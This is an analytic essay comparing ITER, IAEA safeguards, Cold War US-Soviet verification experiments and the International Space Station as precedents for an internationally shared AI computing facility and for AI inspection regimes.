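Sharing the project clearly accounts for the 18 months spent choosing a site. It probably also made the manufacturing faults slower to correct, because the director-general is responsible for the schedule while each Domestic Agency hires its own contractors. He cannot reassign a late part to another country without the consent of the members concerned.

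Recent progress suggests that the arrangement can work reasonably well once the designs are settled. Barabaschi reports that in 2024 and 2025 the project completed all its planned work and stayed within budget, with the same seven members and division of labour. These are the project's own figures, measured against a plan it had just relaxed. Still, they make it hard to blame most of the delay on sharing the work alone. For a computing facility, a delay of even a few years would be the main risk, because AI chips become outdated much faster than steel parts.

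### Russian parts after 2022

Russia continued to deliver parts after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It has produced one of the ring-shaped coils. Its first gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with powerful microwaves, have arrived in France. The other members now rely on Russia more than before. The 2024 plan requires more heating, so the ITER Organization is using agreements with Japan and Russia to obtain at least 40 additional gyrotrons.

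The treaty only partly explains how ITER has held together. It gave the other members no way to expel Russia, but its export-control clause would have let them withhold technology from it. Since Russian parts kept arriving, the governments that imposed sanctions must have left a legal route for them. Payment in kind probably helped, because Russia's original share consists of goods that it pays for and sends to France, so stopping the deliveries would have harmed the West more than Russia.

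Barabaschi told The Economist that no member's contribution was indispensable, but that finding replacements could cause delays. CERN could break with Russia more easily because its accelerator was already running, whereas ITER was half-built. Antena 3 reported that the war has made the project more bureaucratic. The arrangement has not been tested by a member deliberately withholding a critical part.

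### Was fusion simply too far off to fight over?

A common explanation for ITER is that its members were willing to share because nobody expected to profit from fusion for decades. The historical record partly supports this. In the 1980s, Congress put more emphasis on international cooperation as a practical power plant began to seem further away. In 2003, the White House didn't expect fusion power until 2050, so American companies had little to lose.

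But the remote payoff that weakens countries' motive to compete over fusion also weakens their motive to pay for it, which made ITER easy to abandon. Congress pulled the United States out in 1998, partly because fusion met no urgent need.

Investors now expect fusion to pay off sooner. Private investment in fusion worldwide rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, according to International Atomic Energy Agency estimates cited by Antena 3. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its first plasma by 2027. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 66 private projects, including 35 in the United States and 7 in China. In an industry survey, 70 per cent of fusion companies expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035, although companies that need investors have an incentive to give optimistic forecasts.

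Governments are competing too. *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (Kuiken, 2026) lists China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom among the countries with their own fusion strategies. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed less money for ITER while the department reassessed the project's place in American strategy. But the United States has remained a member and by 2026 had delivered every component of the central magnet, according to US ITER's *Project Update* (2026).

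Distance therefore seems to better explain why these states signed than why they have stayed. A member that left now would save little on construction and lose its part in the experiments it had paid for. Members' own companies can also benefit, since the ITER Organization has begun passing technical knowledge to private fusion firms.

The Agreement's 35-year term ends in October 2042, and the last five years are normally for shutting the machine down. That period would begin in 2037, two years before the full-power experiments are due. To run them as planned, all seven members will have to agree by October 2036 to extend the term, by ten years at most. Any of them, including Russia, China and the United States, could refuse, and by then some may have commercial reactors of their own to protect.

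## How does the IAEA check states, and where has checking failed?

CERN and ITER operate with almost no inspectors, but the IAEA's safeguards depend on them. Inspectors are good at measuring what a state declares but much worse at finding what it hides, and they can work only while the state lets them in. In November 2026 they could not establish where Iran kept its near-weapons-grade uranium. The Agency has also never had the authority to inspect the weapons programmes of the United States, Russia or China.

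A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it from the rest. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can therefore supply either a power station or a bomb.

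### A plan to own the dangerous work

In early 1946, a panel of State Department consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear energy. The panel had little faith in inspection and concluded that outlawing the bomb and relying on police-like methods offered no prospect of security, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still operate ordinary reactors and do peaceful research.

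Under the proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the Authority would also have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A joint AI facility on a single site would lack this protection, because the host could seize all the chips at once. Another part of the plan relied on the Authority supplying countries with "denatured" fuel that was useless for weapons, which the panel wrongly thought was technically possible.

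The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His version left most mining and refining to private industry but kept the dangerous plants under international control. Baruch (1946) argued in *The Baruch Plan* that this would make inspection easier. Only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to work out what it was for.

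Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research and to have the sole right to study explosives, because an agency that fell behind would not recognise misuse. This is an early argument for combining a laboratory with an inspectorate. The reasoning behind the proposed MAGIC consortium, which would be the only lawful site for advanced AI, is much the same.

### Sequence, veto and inspection

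The two governments first disagreed about the order of concessions. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's first step was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while requiring little of the Americans. Washington could then have abandoned the process halfway with few losses, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto".

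Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban nuclear weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months, and measures to ensure compliance would follow. Only the United States had nuclear weapons then. American officials refused because they were sending their own troops home and saw the Soviet army in Europe as a threat, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. An account in the National Library of New Zealand's collection describes a Soviet offer, made in later talks, to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, but by then relations were much worse.

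The second dispute was over the veto. In December 1945 the Soviet Union had insisted that the new commission answer on security matters to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto, because most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. That seems right, and it would be equally true of an AI agreement between the United States and China.

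Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946). In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called inspection the basic issue and accused the Soviet side of obscuring it.

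The Soviet position later softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's archive, reports that a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned in October 1946 that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these would have come under the Security Council, so Moscow would have kept its veto over them.

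The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides privately that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

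### The smaller bargain

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest offer, known as Atoms for Peace. The United States, the Soviet Union and other governments would give some uranium to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The Agency's Statute took effect in July 1957, and both superpowers joined. Membership was acceptable to them because it did not require either to stop making bombs or open its weapons plants to inspectors.

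The Statute offers technical help in return for safeguards. A country that receives material or equipment through the Agency promises not to use it for any military purpose and accepts checks on that project. Belfield wants his proposed International AI Agency to have the same double role, promoting research and sharing benefits as well as monitoring compliance.

Civilian nuclear aid can also bring a country closer to a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA had no safeguards on it.

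The NPT expanded the Agency's job by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whether they bought it, received it as aid or produced it themselves. The Agency has done most of its checking since the 1970s under the resulting comprehensive safeguards agreements.

The Agency still provides the technical help that was the other half of the bargain. It has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and in Monaco, and its specialists help countries with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. In the 1990s they helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilized with radiation. This help gives developing countries a reason to support an agency that also inspects them. But the Agency's scientists do not develop enrichment or reprocessing technology for members to share, so the laboratories are a poor precedent for rivals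 who want to study the most dangerous part of a technology together.

Eisenhower's idea of a uranium bank took much longer to realize. Suppliers dealt directly with their customers, and the Agency took delivery of fuel for its own bank only in 2019. The bank, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan, can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. The investor Warren Buffett contributed $50 million, and governments, including the United States and the EU, provided another $100 million.

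A country can buy from the fuel bank if its normal supply fails for reasons beyond its control and it is complying with its safeguards agreement. The bank is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The Agency owns the fuel and Kazakhstan hosts it, so a small part of Baruch's plan survives in the bank. It shows that an international body can own a valuable stock on a member's territory. But the fuel is an ordinary commercial product that can sit unused for years, whereas a shared computer is useful only while people are using it.

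### From a declaration to a warning

A state under comprehensive safeguards first declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building, because they need to know every route material could take out of the plant. From then on, the plant's operator keeps accounts of the material, and the state reports changes in the stock to the IAEA.

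The accounts work much like those of a warehouse. Periodically the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. It should be zero in a store of sealed containers, because inspectors can count the containers. It is almost never zero in a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid and some of it sticks to the equipment. The Agency then has to decide whether the difference is measurement error or theft.

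The IAEA compares the difference with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Critics have long argued that both figures are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less.

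Take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, which is realistic for a large reprocessing plant:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The uncertainty alone is therefore ten bombs' worth, and the smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, inspectors have to set the alarm at about 1.65 times that amount, or 132 kilograms, to keep false alarms to 5 per cent. They would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft only if it exceeded that threshold by another 132 kilograms, for a total of 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

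Measuring more often helps, because the plant handles only about 667 kilograms in a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kilograms. But some errors repeat, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low. Accounting alone cannot protect such a plant, because a thief could use these errors to hide small thefts month after month.

Seals and cameras, which the Agency calls containment and surveillance, cover part of the gap. Inspectors put a seal on a container or door after measuring what is inside, and if the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't need to measure everything again. Cameras record movements at the places where material could leave. They can't measure how much plutonium is in a pipe, but they can show a cask leaving by a route that an honest operator wouldn't use.

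Together these devices maintain what the Agency calls continuity of knowledge. If the power fails or somebody removes a camera, inspectors have to measure the stock again, and they may never find out what happened in the meantime.

IAEA inspectors count and weigh items and use detectors that identify material by its radiation. They pick items at random so that the operator cannot predict which ones they will test. If an operator has replaced 10 of 100 identical containers with dummies, an inspector who tests 25 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. Inspectors also send small samples to laboratories for more exact measurement. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths, because even a microscopic particle of uranium shows how far it was enriched.

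Analysts in Vienna compare the accounts and samples with satellite images, trade records and information from governments, and the Agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. If the director-general finds a serious breach, he reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council and General Assembly but has considerable discretion over when. The Council needs nine votes and no veto to pass a binding measure, so the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish can still protect a violator.

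### Iraq's unvisited buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter, and at undeclared plants elsewhere.

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. The Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to any place they chose. In June 1991 inspectors tracked down a convoy of lorries carrying large magnets, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep them away. The magnets belonged to machines that separate uranium-235 by a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment work, and the Board found it in breach of its safeguards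 agreement.

The material that Iraq had declared was still there, so the accounting had worked as designed. But the design directed inspectors to declared material and gave them little chance of finding a separate programme. The declared fuel was not very secure either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a plan to take highly enriched uranium from this fuel and make a bomb between inspections, but the war interrupted it.

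An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it examined only the data centres that governments reported. A joint facility might keep perfect records while a member did secret work in another building.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

The Agency caught North Korea much sooner. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods.

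Inspectors took samples at North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the reprocessing took place. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from it. American satellite images showed two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden more waste.

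In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection of the two sites. The agreement gave it this power, but it had hardly ever used it. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions.

The samples could show that the declaration was false, but inspectors needed to see the waste to find out how much plutonium North Korea was hiding. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and froze the plant under a 1994 deal with the United States. It expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection gave the other governments 13 years of warning before the test, but they could not agree on any measure that stopped the weapons program.

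### What the Additional Protocol changed

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, mainly in response to Iraq. A state that adopts it must declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. This makes it harder to run a secret programme, because a false account of one activity may conflict with what the Agency learns about another.

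Inspectors also get wider access. They can normally visit a place covered by the declaration at 24 hours' notice, or any building on a nuclear site at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take environmental samples at other locations when they have questions to resolve. These rules would have covered the hidden buildings at Tuwaitha but might not have uncovered Iraq's remote plants, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there.

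The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. The Agency only considers whether all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use if that state has the protocol in force. For other states under comprehensive safeguards, it usually concludes only that declared material is in peaceful use. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it, and was able to stop both times.

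### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran's secret enrichment programme became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group named a site at Natanz. Inspectors visited early the next year and found, through sampling and questioning, that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accept closer monitoring. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

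In 2018 the Agency began a separate investigation into traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. Iran could not explain them to the Agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found it in non-compliance. That same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, reports that they never went because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

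The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety at the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, according to the Agency report that Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In September the Agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution demanding information.

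A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran had signed a preliminary deal to end it, the Agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). By November, talks on nuclear limits had made no progress.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, after delaying the step three times since its June 2025 finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Both countries can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council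 over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Before the bombing, inspectors were in Iran's plants almost daily, and the Agency put the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The Agency thinks that over 200 kilograms of the stock are still at one site, but it cannot check. It also cannot verify another 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, which describes the Agency's report of 13 November 2026. Grossi wrote in that report that his staff had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any.

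Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that inspectors have recently seen only the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small steps. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026) reported. Grossi had told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran wants him to condemn these strikes explicitly.

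Iran has an obvious interest in blaming the strikes for its refusal, and it had left the Agency's questions about the uranium traces unanswered for years before the strikes. But its complaint reflects a real problem for inspection between enemies, because a government that expects to be bombed will hesitate to reveal where its most valuable equipment is. Military action followed the Agency's findings twice in 18 months, though that does not prove that the findings caused the attacks or that attackers used inspectors' information. Fear of attack could also affect AI inspection if governments came to regard large data centres as military targets.

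### The states that inspect themselves

The NPT's duty to accept safeguards applies only to members without nuclear weapons. The five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have made voluntary agreements with the Agency instead. Each offers a list of civilian plants, and the Agency chooses a few to inspect. These states can leave out anything connected with national security and take plants off the list.

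The Americans made their offer in 1967 because industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden only their own companies and expose commercial secrets. The offer was meant to keep competition fair, and nobody expected it to restrain the American arsenal. Even a perfect inspection record at the chosen plants would not show how many warheads the country was building elsewhere.

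An "IAEA for AI" that copied this arrangement would inspect countries that are behind in AI and let the United States and China decide what to show. Supporters could design an AI agency without the NPT's distinction, but they would then be asking the two leading powers to accept what the nuclear powers have refused since 1946, and the IAEA's record would not help them make the case.

The voluntary agreements are a closer precedent for a joint computing facility. Nuclear powers have let international inspectors into civilian plants that those powers chose, and Washington and Beijing might do the same with a shared data centre. Inspectors could then confirm how members used that centre, but not what either country did in its own. When Washington and Moscow wanted to check each other's weapons, they made separate agreements and sent their own inspectors.

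## What have Washington and Moscow built and measured together?

In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's secret test sites, and in 1990 their governments ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974. The two countries later designed a way to check plutonium from warheads without revealing secret details about it, but never used it. Their weapons laboratories also worked together for about twenty years, mostly with American money. The largest machine they share is the International Space Station, which does not involve China and has outlasted most of their other cooperation.

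### A limit without an agreed measure

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows that this limit had little to do with verification. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, though both governments said they were observing it.

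Each side planned to check the other with seismometers, which record the waves an explosion sends through the earth. Analysts turned the strength of the waves into a yield with a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local rock

American scientists had worked out A and B mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. The problem had already appeared in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an explosion in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

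In 1977 a scientific panel agreed that the Soviet figures needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. The standard method was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and a government that cheated could not know which way the error would fall. Analysts could also have combined independent kinds of wave:

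combined uncertainty factor = e^(ln 2 ÷ √number of methods)

Two methods reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.6, and three reduce it to 1.5.

President Reagan wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The government claimed an accuracy of 30 per cent. This accuracy depended on careful preparation, since an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the result by about 50 kilotons.

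CORRTEX can measure only a test that the host has announced, so it cannot help police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine agree with him. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that had installed its own seismic stations around the Soviet site, so he was not neutral. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

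### Nevada and Semipalatinsk

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, which would try both methods on one explosion in each country. Twenty Americans flew to Semipalatinsk in January 1988. They were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants in Los Alamos Science. A Soviet team visited Nevada later that month.

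The rules ran to 105 pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes 45 Soviet specialists living at the Nevada site while the United States conducted six other tests. An orange plastic fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and Americans could enter only by invitation. Signs beside the cables to the bomb warned that guards could use deadly force. Each side could search the other's luggage, and in July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in the crates of three Americans. Washington called it a misunderstanding and did not send the three back. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

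The first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August, slightly embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX reportedly measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. Nobody had cheated. A method with an error of 30 per cent can easily give such readings for a 140-kiloton test. The second explosion was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate its yield as 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements.

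The White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The claim was fair, but the experiments supported the seismic method at least as well.

Both sides learned more than the two yields. They exchanged rock cores and the yields and geology of five earlier tests each, and an American official said his country had never seen Soviet yields before. The Americans found that Soviet electronics were better than expected. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had broken the agreed limits by sending two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details of the bomb's performance. An American participant thought he just wanted to show them off.

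A cable close enough to measure a bomb may also pick up signals that reveal how the bomb works. Engineers from both countries therefore designed "anti-intrusiveness devices" to block such signals, and were still negotiating the details in October 1990.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it took effect that December. The treaty's new protocol used both methods. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible, whereas van der Vink and Paine think the real obstacle was American reluctance to restrict testing. These views are compatible, because the experiment gave a government a respectable way to drop its objections but could not make it want a treaty.

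By then the treaty mattered less, because both countries had tested large new warheads before the limit applied and the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. The experiment was still good value for the $25 million that the United States spent on the Nevada test. It also produced the personal contacts that the laboratories later relied on.

### A machine that answers yes or no

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to place plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material was still in secret shapes and compositions. Ordinary safeguards could not do this, because inspectors' detailed measurements could reveal weapon design information, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build a bomb.

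Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the negotiators considered verifying that an object was a warhead of a particular model but decided that this would reveal too much. They settled for showing that a sealed container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. An inspector would therefore not know whether the container held a warhead part or a plain lump of metal.

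The check would first use a detector to record gamma rays, whose energies show whether plutonium is present. The same rays also show the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is at least ten to one in Russian and American weapons. A second detector would count neutrons, which plutonium-240 releases in small bursts when its atoms split spontaneously. Combining the neutron count with the ratio would give the total mass of plutonium.

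The full readings would reveal the secrets, so they have to stay behind an information barrier. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares each result with an agreed limit and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". If the limit for mass were 2 kilograms, a container with 2.1 kilograms and one with 4 would give the same result. The limit must not change between measurements, because an inspector who could choose a new one each time could narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 60 grams in seven measurements.

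The owner of the plutonium has to trust that the cabinet holds no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector has to trust that no hidden switch turns every answer into "pass". It is hard to satisfy both, because each will suspect a cabinet the other built. The inspector cannot take the cabinet away for examination after it has measured a secret object. Testing it on known samples helps, but those have to be unclassified and may differ a lot from the real items.

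Shea quotes the project's final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. But VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* says he listed instrument authentication among the unresolved issues. The method was probably less ready than the final report suggests, though more work might have fixed that. Scientists did demonstrate a prototype in 2009.

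Politics stopped the project first. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention away from it, and the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. In November 2001 the negotiators were close to a model agreement, but a year later the governments had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it. Each state was free to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model text could still be used.

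### Paying the people who built the bombs

Soviet weapons scientists began proposing joint research before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii, from the secret weapons centre Arzamas-16, made a written offer to Max Fowler of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Both men used explosives to create very strong magnetic fields, and they had followed each other's work since the 1960s. Fowler took the letter home but had no way to answer it.

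Washington became interested when it feared that unpaid Russian scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or Iraq. In December 1991 the energy secretary asked his laboratory directors how to keep those scientists at home. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, suggested asking the Russians, and two months later he flew to Arzamas-16.

The laboratories signed their first contracts in October 1992 and ran a joint experiment at Arzamas-16 in September 1993. In October 1993 Russian scientists measured the properties of a superconductor at Los Alamos. From 1994 the two sides also worked on locks, sensors and accounts for Russia's nuclear material, and by 1996 this programme had grown from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight. This programme was the most useful part of the cooperation because it made bomb material harder to steal.

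The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States worked together on a larger scale through the International Science and Technology Center, which they founded in Moscow. It opened in 1994 and ran the programme for former weapons scientists in which CERN took part. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* reports about 2,760 projects, 74,000 participants and more than $860 million spent. That is roughly $11,600 per participant, including money spent on equipment. A mid-level Russian researcher at the time might earn $100 a month.

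It is harder to say what the Center prevented. Schweitzer (2012), its first executive director, thinks it greatly reduced the danger that expertise would spread. But most participants kept their jobs at weapons institutes, and the Center could pay them for peaceful work without knowing what they did the rest of the time. According to the National Academies, American government auditors warned in 1995 that they might still be doing weapons work part-time.

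Russia gave notice in July 2011 that it would leave. Its officials said the country had recovered and no longer needed foreign programmes that reached into its security establishment. The laboratory work ended more abruptly in December 2014, when Russia stopped most joint work on nuclear security after it annexed Crimea and the West imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association reported that the upgrades at eight sites would not be finished with American money. In October 2016 Russia also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research.

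Hecker (2016) rejects the Russian claim that Washington took advantage of a weak country, and says that Russia lost no nuclear secrets. He helped create the programme, but American participants had much the same impression of the early contacts, in which the Russians were usually keener. The Russians wanted money and scientific recognition, and the Americans wanted access and safer stockpiles. That exchange depended on Russia being poor. China today can pay its own researchers, so an American offer of salaries would win very little cooperation from it.

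### The space station and its absent member

Russia joined the American-led space station project in 1993, partly because Washington wanted to keep Russian engineers employed. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in 1998. The partners own separate parts of the station. Each registers the modules it provides and keeps legal control over them, and an invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered the module. A Russian company built the first module, Zarya, but it belongs to the United States because the United States paid for it.

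Neither main partner can easily run the station alone. Its orbit slowly decays, and Russian thrusters and visiting cargo ships have provided most of the boosts that raise it again. American solar panels supply power to the Russian side, and American gyroscopes keep the station steady without using fuel. From the space shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets.

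In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian officials threatened to leave the station. That July they announced that Russia would leave "after 2024", but in the same month the two space agencies agreed to fly each other's crews. Russia later committed to staying until 2028. If it had left, its cosmonauts would have had nowhere to work in orbit, and the Americans would have had to replace the Russian thrusters while people were on board.

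The International Space Station is the best evidence that rivals can share a machine through a serious conflict. But the station is easy to divide among its partners. Attaching a Russian module does not by itself give Russian engineers access to American software, and the partners still restrict the transfer of technical data. A shared cluster of AI chips on which every member ran its models would lack this separation unless someone built it in.

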